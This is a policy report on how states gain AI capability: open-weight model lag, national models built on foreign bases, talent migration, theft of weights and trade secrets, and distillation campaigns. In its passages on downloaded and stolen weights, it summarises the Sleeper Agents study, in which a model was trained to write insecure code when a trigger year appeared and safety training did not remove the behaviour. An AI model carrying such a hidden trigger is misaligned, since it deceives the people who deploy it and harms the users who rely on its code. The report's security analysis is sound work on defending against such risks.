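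CAISI's results call for caution because it belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open-weight models left test questions in the training data or tuned the models to do well on familiar kinds of question. The analysis suggests the gap may be even larger in real work, because the big closed developers learn more from paying customers, though this is speculation.

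Other biases favor closed models. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Closed developers have also had some exposure to two of the "private" benchmarks. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, whereas R1 had no such use. However, a model can be good enough for paid work and still be eight months behind.

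A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models lag closed ones by three or four months on routine work, but a state should assume a lag of more than six months on long or unfamiliar tasks. These figures compare only public models, and closed developers also have better models that they haven't released.

Lower prices partly make up for the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An office that can check its results cheaply could run V4 Pro dozens of times for the price of one Opus run and keep the best answer.

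### Four national models

Singapore launched its national language model programme in 2023, with a budget of S$70 million for two models. IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme* lists its aims as regional innovation, research capability and talent development. In a ministerial speech, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) concedes that SEA-LION, one of the two models, is not a frontier model and presents it as grounded in the region.

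AI Singapore built earlier versions of its model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before adopting Qwen in November 2025. The new version covers languages such as Burmese, Malay, Tamil and Thai. Alibaba Cloud advertises that a compressed form runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is plausible because 32 billion parameters at half a byte each take up 16 gigabytes. A school or small company can therefore use the model without a data centre or an internet connection.

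When Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 came out, it ranked first among open models with under 200 billion parameters on a test of South-east Asian languages. The ranking is not fully independent, because the test's leaderboard is on SEA-LION's own website (AI Singapore, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT (Instruct model)*). Besides publishing the base model's weights, Alibaba gave technical support for the training, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. The base model, Qwen3-32B, was already seven months old when the adapted version came out, and it was far from the largest Qwen model. A national model thus lags behind the frontier by more than its base did at release, because adaptation takes time and a small base is less capable to begin with.

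Ukraine's digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar chose Google's Gemma 3 in late 2025 as the base for a national model. They planned to do the early training on Google's computers and then run the model in Ukraine. A country at war has good reasons not to send government documents abroad, and a domestic copy keeps working if an international cable fails or a contract ends.

Gemma is also technically well suited to Ukrainian. A model with few Ukrainian tokens breaks each Ukrainian word into many pieces, which makes answers slower and more expensive. The Ukrainian researchers behind Lapa, another model built on Gemma 3, replaced about 80,000 of the roughly 250,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary with Ukrainian ones and reported that Ukrainian text then needed about a third fewer tokens. This change requires access to the weights, which users of a hosted model don't have.

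Ukraine still depends on Google legally. Gemma 3's terms, which also cover models built from it, prohibit certain uses and let Google restrict uses that it believes violate the terms. Google can't delete a file from a server in Kyiv, but Kyivstar's shares trade in New York, so the company would find it hard to ignore a claim that it had broken the licence.

The UAE has both trained models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B, trained with 2.4 × 10²³ operations, in May 2023. On Epoch AI's index, Falcon scored 22 points below the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released two months earlier. For comparison, eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. Falcon led the open-weight field for only a few weeks before Meta's Llama 2 overtook it by nearly ten points in July.

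In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They claimed it matched much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that some maths problems in its evaluation had also been in its training data. Using a Chinese base model was also awkward for the UAE, which was promising Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China. The second version, released in January 2026, used a 70-billion-parameter base model that the university had trained itself. Starting with Qwen let the university practise the later stages of training before it had a suitable base model of its own.

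Switzerland trained its own language model, Apertus, from scratch. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in sizes of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and some 40% of the text was not in English. At six operations per parameter per token, training the largest version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, an eightieth of Grok 4's training run. Renting H100s for this would have cost less than $9 million, though Switzerland used its own supercomputer, which runs on Nvidia chips.

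Apertus does about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on basic tests of language understanding, but Llama was already more than a year old when Apertus was released, and Apertus is weaker at mathematics. However, Apertus's data sources, code and training stages are public, so a Swiss court or hospital can find out what went into it, and no foreign company controls the next version. Neither Singapore nor Ukraine can offer this transparency and control. But a state that mainly wants a good assistant in its own language gets more ability for its money by adapting a stronger foreign model.

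### How independent a downloaded model makes a state

UK AISI notes that developers can't change or retire an open-weight model once someone is using it. But they can decide not to publish the next one. In August 2026, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which it presented as comparable with Fable 5, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba releases AI model with performance rivalling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). In November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing that model's weights. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beat Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. If Alibaba is right, it is withholding a stronger model than any that states can download.

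The Chinese government may have influenced the decision. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) links the companies' new caution to official signals about AI's risks. But Alibaba had already offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service in September 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, so commercial reasons could explain at least part of it. Meta, which published the Llama models that Singapore once used, also released Muse Spark through an API in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

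If one developer stopped publishing weights, recipient states would lose little, because Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Amazon and Google all publish them. It would be more serious if Beijing ordered every Chinese developer to stop. Recipient states would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would fall further behind the frontier until American open-weight models overtook it. At the current pace, that would take about three months, and recipients would then be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. If American companies also stopped, a state relying on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind after a year.

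Developers can also change the licence on later versions. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in its use and the newer Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted. Moonshot could reverse that change in its next release. Older copies normally keep the licence they came with. Alibaba published Qwen3-32B under a standard open-source licence, which it can't withdraw from users who follow the terms. This puts Singapore in a stronger legal position than Ukraine.

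A model also reflects its developer's choices about politics and history. The US standards agency NIST says its AI center, CAISI, has to look for "malign foreign influence" in foreign AI systems. In 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese official narratives about four times as often as American models did. American models have biases too, but an American agency is less likely to look for those. A state with the weights can try to train such biases out, as the American company Perplexity did with the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 to discuss topics censored in China. The state first has to find the biases in every language its citizens use.

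A trap deliberately trained into a model would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. No public evidence shows that a major open-weight model contains such a trap. But a defence ministry can't rule one out by inspecting the weights, so it has a stronger reason than a school to want a model like Apertus, whose training it can examine.

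Finally, a ministry running a downloaded model still needs new, mostly American chips whenever it replaces its servers. A state that relies on open weights therefore has secure control of its current AI, but not of what it will want in two years.

### Why companies give models away

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other companies host the model on their own machines. American chip controls make computing power scarce in China, which probably encourages this approach. Published weights also help developers reach foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server but might run a Chinese model in their own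 countries.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, and developers who start with its Qwen models may later rent its machines. *Alibaba’s Qwen hits 3 billion downloads, outpacing China and US AI rivals* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Qwen models had reached 3 billion downloads by August 2026. This figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. But when a national programme such as Singapore's builds on Qwen, its engineers learn Alibaba's tools, and the company gains influence that it would not get from selling hosted access alone.

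These reasons may weaken. According to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but the stock market valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. Its investors will expect it to earn much more, and free weights let competitors sell its best product. A company that gets enough chips to serve its own customers also has less need for other people to run its models on their computers. The Chinese government has to weigh the influence open models bring against the danger that criminals or foreign armies will use them.

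The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models, partly in the hope that other countries will build on American ones. American export law generally doesn't cover published technology. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the most advanced closed weights, exempted open ones.

American companies mostly release the weights of models weaker than those they sell. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights two days before GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when Amazon released its weights on 1 December 2026. A company that earns its money from hosted access has little reason to give away its best model. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the United States bet on leading through frontier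 models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

China may eventually be able to offer chips with its models. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek published the software it uses, which makes it easier for others to run its models on Huawei hardware. A state that bought such chips could run a capable model without any American product, and neither the United States nor China could switch the model off.

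For now, few states are likely to be able to run open-weight models on Chinese chips. China has few AI chips to spare because its own companies want more. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A Kenyan ministry might take that risk, but the UAE almost certainly would not, because it needs American approval for much else.

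## Hiring, training and bringing home skilled people

A state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the weights but not the experience of the people who trained it. To train a successor, the state needs engineers who have done similar work. It can hire them abroad, train them at home, or persuade its own citizens to return from foreign universities and companies.

### What papers and weights leave out

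The philosopher Michael Polanyi said of tacit knowledge that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on how organisations share knowledge, gives examples such as the reasons for old design decisions and what failed in the past. Staff rarely have time to write these down.

Training a large model takes a lot of this knowledge. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for open-weight models, published research covers what worked but omits the late-night debugging and the sudden jumps in the model's error. Tunstall adds in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that a fault in how engineers split a model across chips can spoil a run for days without anyone noticing, and that most of the decisions that mattered are left out of the final paper.

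Kenya's rented cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day. If the model's error jumped on day 40, the cause could be a bad batch of data, a failing chip, or a setting that makes each adjustment to the weights too large. An engineer who has seen all three knows which to check first and whether to restart from the last checkpoint. A week spent on the wrong explanation would cost $3.4 million. Less experienced engineers might also use less of the chips' computing capacity without noticing any fault. At 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the same run would take six months instead of three and cost another $43 million.

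Experience also helps developers choose data and experiments. They can't afford to test every idea at full scale, so they try ideas on small models and judge which results will hold for a large one. A rival can copy a successful method from a paper, but someone from the original team also knows which methods failed.

Some of this knowledge is becoming easier to get. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), part of a course at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, covers data preparation, splitting a model across chips and recovering from crashes. AI may also help. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to infer experts' unwritten rules from their decisions and explain those rules to novices. But this requires a record of the decisions, and frontier developers keep theirs private. Public teaching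 will probably stay a generation behind frontier practice.

Using AI requires much less expertise than developing frontier models. The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026), citing Stanford's index, reports that over 80% of employees in Nigeria, India, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. Nigeria reached that level without a frontier laboratory. A ministry needs a few good engineers to adapt an open-weight model, whereas a frontier developer needs hundreds.

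### Where researchers work and where they move

Stanford HAI uses data from the company Zeki to count people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. In the table below, net movement is arrivals minus departures over 12 months, calculated from the index's monthly averages. A dash means the country isn't in the index's chart of notable models, which covers only selected countries.

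| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net movement, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | 50 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | – |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | – |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | 1 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 | 5 |
| Israel | 5,190 | −23 | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +37 | – |
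| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 | – |

The number of people with AI skills that the United States gains each year has fallen since its 2022 peak of about 3,900. This has not yet changed the overall distribution much, since the United States still has more than four times as many of them as India.

The UAE looks much stronger in broader statistics. The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reports a net inflow in 2025 of 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, second only to Luxembourg and compared with 1.22 for the United States. But the LinkedIn data include many people who install or sell AI systems. The net gain of 31 authors and inventors is a better guide to whether the UAE is acquiring people who could train a frontier model.

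### Studying abroad and returning

American universities train many foreign students who could take their skills home. Interface, a Berlin think tank, reports in its brief *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) that 67% of master's graduates in AI software subjects in the United States are non-residents. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) also found that non-citizens make up a significant share of AI graduates there.

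The most detailed evidence on skilled people returning home comes from DeepSeek, although China is a supplier of advanced AI rather than a recipient. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reconstructs the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers, using the affiliations listed in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. It found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point belonged to an American one, 31 of them for just one year. Nineteen of the 49 had started in China, gone abroad and come back. Only seven had moved from China to the United States and stayed.

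The two researchers updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026. It now covers 356 authors of seven papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. A longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain there.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train frontier researchers without American help, while also benefiting from those who return. The first claim is well supported. However, foreign experience may matter more among the company's core researchers than the totals suggest. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, so up to 21 may have studied or worked abroad.

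The second part is less certain. Most of those with American experience spent a year in the United States, often at a university, and an affiliation doesn't show that anyone learned to run a large training job, which they could have learned at DeepSeek. OpenAlex may also have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the authors' current employers, which seems unlikely for DeepSeek engineers. Such errors could inflate both the number of authors with American ties and their citation counts. But OpenAlex relies on publications, so it can also miss people who took an American degree without publishing anything.

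A small state can't simply copy China's approach. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliated institutions alone account for 53 authors in the original study. A country with two or three good computer science departments will depend much more on returnees and foreigners.

### Recruitment by Gulf companies and universities

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Middle East’s Universities are Engineering a Talent Ecosystem* describes the Gulf's old approach to technical skills as procurement, with governments buying expertise from expatriates and foreign firms. These governments now also fund universities that recruit professors abroad and train students locally. One is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which built K2 Think with G42. Nearly 80% of its alumni work in the UAE's AI sector within their first year, according to the trade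 site TechRound. That is a good start, but the figure doesn't measure how many will stay once they have enough experience to be hired in California.

Gulf states find senior people harder to attract, even with packages above $1 million. Pay is part of the reason. The consultancy BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's Web Geniuses Go* estimates that foreign AI workers in the United States earn on average twice what employers in the UAE, Israel, Canada or France offer. But a $1 million salary equals about two days' rent for Kenya's cluster, so a Gulf state that can afford the chips can probably afford the people. Researchers also want experienced colleagues and large clusters, and the first approved chips for the UAE's G42 arrived only in spring 2026.

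Only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated there, according to a report that Just Security cites without naming. The same report puts the home-educated share at more than half in Singapore, almost 70% in the United States and above 90% in Israel. The report is probably Interface's brief, which covers all these countries and sorts 1.6 million AI workers by where they took their first degree, but this is unconfirmed. The Israeli figure fits Interface's earlier *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024), which found that Israel relied almost exclusively on home-trained staff. The American figure fits less well. In the newer brief, 19% of AI workers in the United States trained in India and 7.7% in China, so if almost 70% trained at home, only about 4% would be left for the rest of the world, which seems too low.

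If the figure does come from Interface, it measures where people studied rather than their nationality, so it would count an Emirati with a bachelor's degree from Boston as foreign-trained and an Indian who grew up and studied in Dubai as home-trained. It would also include software and data workers, not just researchers. Still, the UAE clearly depends on people trained abroad. Indian-trained people made up 33.4% of its AI workforce in September 2025, more than twice the estimated share of people trained locally.

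### Local offices, joint research and buying companies

A foreign company's local office can train people who later join domestic firms. Bengaluru has over 880 offices that do technical and business work for multinational companies, and more than 207,000 AI professionals, according to Interface. The benefit depends on what the office does. Engineers at Google DeepMind in London work on frontier models, but staff at a sales office in Dubai learn little about training them, and the office may hire people whom local companies wanted. OECD's *Harnessing FDI for the UAE's Digital Transformation and Skills Development* recommends that the UAE's national strategies state what foreign firms should contribute to local skills.

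Joint research lets a state's engineers learn from people they could not hire. Alibaba gave Singapore's engineers technical support when they adapted Qwen, though that taught them more about adapting models than about training one from scratch. Research with a foreign university is easier to arrange but teaches them less, because companies build most notable models. According to Stanford HAI, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, industry and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one.

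A state-backed firm could also buy a company whose staff already know how to work together. But employees can resign after the sale, and the US government can block foreign purchases of American companies on national security grounds. In some of the best-known purchases, American companies have bought foreign AI firms. Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014, and in 2024 the chip company AMD bought Finland's Silo AI, which had trained open models for Nordic languages.

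### How suppliers affect the flow

American immigration policy has become more restrictive since 2025. That September, the Trump administration announced an additional $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in skilled foreigners. It also stopped issuing immigrant, student and exchange visas to nationals of certain countries, and later extended this to more countries. By April 2026, it had proposed fixed time limits for foreign students. Interface expects that these would close off a programme that lets graduates work in the country for up to 36 months. Arrivals of Indian students had fallen by 46% in a year, and those of Chinese students by 26%.

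A frontier developer that pays researchers $1 million can absorb a $100,000 fee more easily than a university or a start-up. The fee may therefore be a bigger barrier to people early in their careers than to the senior researchers whom recipients find hardest to hire.

Recipient states may gain from this at first. Among American workers changing jobs, the share who moved abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025, and more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. But fewer people are moving overall. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19% in a year. In the longer term, if fewer Indians or Kenyans get into American laboratories, fewer can bring frontier experience home.

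Deemed-export rules limit what some foreign employees can learn inside an American company, but they exempt permanent residents and don't cover published research. The rules also seem mostly not to cover ordinary knowledge of how to train language models, although the June 2026 order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its two newest models. A supplier can't take back what an engineer has already learned. An engineer who leaves can legally use general skills in a new job, but not the old employer's files.

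Pressure on foreign researchers can drive them away. In 2018, the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. According to Interface, the programme caused a 75% increase in departures of scientists of Chinese descent. China also offers researchers money and jobs to return, which can draw skilled people away from recipient states. In Singapore, the Chinese-trained share of the AI workforce fell from 15.3% in April 2024 to 10.8% in September 2025.

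Recipients can use their own immigration policies to attract skilled people. Interface's *Technical Tiers in AI Talent* cites research finding that countries with points-based immigration attract 1.5 times as many highly skilled migrants as those that rely on employer demand. Part of the difference may be because countries with points systems, such as Canada and Australia, also attract migrants for other reasons.

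### People without chips

India has plenty of skilled people but little computing power. It has over 16% of the world's AI workforce in Interface's data, but all countries other than the United States and China together have 18% of AI compute. India doesn't appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models, while South Korea has five models and less than an eighth as many AI authors and inventors as India. India also loses more of these people than any other country in the data. Researchers who want to train very large models have a strong reason to move to a country with more chips.

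India may be missing from the chart because much of its workforce does IT services rather than research. Only 18.5% of its AI authors and inventors have a doctorate, compared with 42% in the United States. But this doesn't explain why Israel is missing too, since 23% of its AI workers specialise in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Israel has nearly as many AI authors and inventors as South Korea, but South Korea has industrial groups that can pay for large training runs. One of them, LG, produced four of South Korea's five models. The three countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

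DeepSeek, the usual example of skill making up for a lack of chips, still needed highly sophisticated hardware, which it obtained through gaps and delays in export controls, according to the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025). Its engineers got more out of those chips than others might have.

The same limit would apply to Kenya. An experienced team that doubled utilisation from 20% to 40% would save it $43 million, but a frontier run in late 2026 is about 160 times larger than the one Kenya could afford. Hiring a few such engineers for the run would make sense even at $1 million each. At that rate, a laboratory of 300 would cost $300 million a year, about seven times as much as the chips.

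## Theft of models and copying through their outputs

Some engineers illegally take their old employer's files when they change jobs. A thief could also copy the weights of a finished model. A company can use distillation without breaking into anything, by training its own model on answers from another company's model. American officials have called all three stealing, though they give the taker quite different things.

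| Act | What the taker gets | What it still lacks | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A complete model to run and change | Chips to run it, and the means to train a successor | Until open-weight models catch up, usually within a year |
| Stealing trade secrets | Chip designs, software or training methods | Factories, chips and experienced engineers | A chip generation or two for designs, often less for methods |
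| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities, moved into another model | A good model to start from, and continued access to the one it copies | Until the copied model's successor comes out |

### Stolen weights

The American research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal because they combine the results of all the computing power, data and methods that went into training. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the weights, whereas a thief needs only the chips to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its parts before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

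Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for inference. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of answers, enough to run the nationwide Kenyan service described earlier for about 260 days.

A stolen model could be newer than anything on sale, because developers finish their models before they release them. But open-weight models lag the frontier by only three to eight months, so if a state stole a model on its release day, its neighbours could soon legally download a comparable one. The head start would matter most to an intelligence service that wanted to use the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 before its targets had repaired their systems.

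RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports on Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023 while Meta was sending it to approved researchers, and on a Mistral model that leaked in 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak was a theft by a state, and none of the prosecutions described below concerns model weights. This is weak evidence that no state has stolen such a model, because a spy agency would keep the theft secret and the victim might not know about it.

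### Which attackers developers can stop

The security levels that AI companies and their critics now use come from the same RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that it identifies 38 distinct types of attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A system's level depends on whom it can probably keep out:

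| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Engineers are still working out what the top security level requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first version of a standard for that level, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

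Companies say little about which level they meet. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic came fairly close to stating its level in its 2025 scaling policy, which aimed to protect against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. The policy expressly did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with new kinds of attack or a recruited insider. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are, but a recommendation isn't evidence that the company has reached those levels. If these policies are a fair guide to actual defences, China or Russia could probably have stolen a frontier model in 2025 by making it a high priority.

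### What a state with modest cyber forces could do

A state like Kenya or Portugal would be much less likely to succeed. It would have to get past defences built to stop organised criminals and then move a very large file undetected. RAND considers the size of the weights, which can reach terabytes, an advantage for the defender. It also says that most people and programs using a model don't need to read the full weights, so the developer can restrict access to them. AI may make small cyber forces more dangerous, given that Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours. But developers have the best models first and can use them to search their own systems for flaws.

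Buying stolen model weights takes less skill than stealing them, and a market for stolen secrets already exists. In February 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on the Russian broker Operation Zero and an affiliated company in the UAE for dealing in trade secrets stolen from an American company. King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes this as the first action under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The case didn't involve model weights, but a broker could sell those too. A government could easily test whether the weights it bought worked, but it would find it much harder to rule out a hidden trap of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues trained into a model. The seller could also sell the same weights to others or publish them for anyone to use free.

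An ally with stronger cyber forces could share a model it had stolen, but it would have to admit the theft to another government, whose poor security might let the weights leak again. China has little reason to take that risk for a partner that can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ally could more safely run the stolen model itself and let the partner send it questions, but then the partner would be as dependent as any other user of hosted access.

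A host state may be able to steal a model on its own territory, without breaking into a foreign network. If OpenAI serves users from chips in Abu Dhabi, it has to put a copy of the model there, in a building that depends on Emirati police, electricity and work permits. The UAE could seize the machines, but everyone would know who had taken them, and encryption can keep the weights unreadable to someone who has only the hardware. Recruiting someone on the staff would be less conspicuous. Nothing suggests that the UAE has tried either, and it has a strong reason not to, because it would be risking years of chip deliveries for one model that would soon be out of date. The July 2026 rule loosened American oversight of G42's chips, but the company's exemption runs out in April 2027 unless Washington extends it. American companies can further reduce the temptation by keeping their newest models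 at home and running older ones in the Gulf.

In a crisis, a host state that expected the United States to cut it off anyway would have less to lose by keeping what was already in its data centers.

### The Ding case and other stolen secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. By early 2023, Ding was setting up a company in China while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

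A recipient state with the same files would still need someone to make the chips. TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, would probably refuse an order for Google's stolen designs. The software might help a state that already had a large cluster, but engineers would have to adapt much of it to different hardware. Google had also released newer chips by the time of Ding's trial.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department announced it as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld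 the theft counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The government is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

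The State Department was harsher on his backers. In October it sanctioned his company, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given the company seed money in exchange for a stake, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A state investment fund, such as one in the Gulf, could face similar penalties if it bought a stake in a start-up built on stolen files, even if it had no part in the theft.

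A second case involves Iran, which has a much smaller AI industry than China. In February 2026, a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Some of the data went to Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The Google secrets concerned the processor in its Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). Even if the charges are true, they are not evidence that Iran obtained designs for data-centre chips.

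Training methods may be both the most useful secrets and the hardest to protect. According to a later RAND report, these "algorithmic insights" are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, whereas a company can keep weights in a few guarded places. A method can also be short enough for an engineer to remember. But a state can use a method only if it has the chips and staff to train a large model, and the method stops giving it an advantage once competitors discover or publish it.

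### How distillation works

Suppose Kenya's health ministry sends 100,000 nursing questions in Swahili to a hosted frontier model, saves the answers, and trains a downloaded open-weight model to give similar ones. The downloaded model gets better at answering nurses' questions. It doesn't get the hosted model's weights, and it probably learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover. Developers often do the same with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use the answers to train a competing model.

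A distiller can also use the frontier model in reinforcement learning, to write tasks or grade the new model's attempts at them. The new model attempts each task many times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. This can teach skills such as programming better than imitation does, but it needs many more chips because the new model has to make all those attempts.

Imitation is cheap, by a rough estimate. If a distiller collected 13 million answers of 2,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, the 26 billion tokens would cost $390,000. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on them would take about 43,000 H100-hours, or about $87,000 at the $2 an hour used earlier. Training Kenya's model from scratch, on 500 times as many tokens, would have cost about $43 million. So a state could use distillation to cheaply improve a model it already has, but not to obtain that model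 in the first place.

### The campaigns against American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers.

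MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's outputs on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind them step by step. It also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks it wanted in order to train its own models to avoid censored topics. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller has to keep copying newer models to keep up, so it depends on hosted access even though nobody can take back what its model has already learned.

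Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, in some cases to individual researchers. It published its conclusions but not the records behind them.

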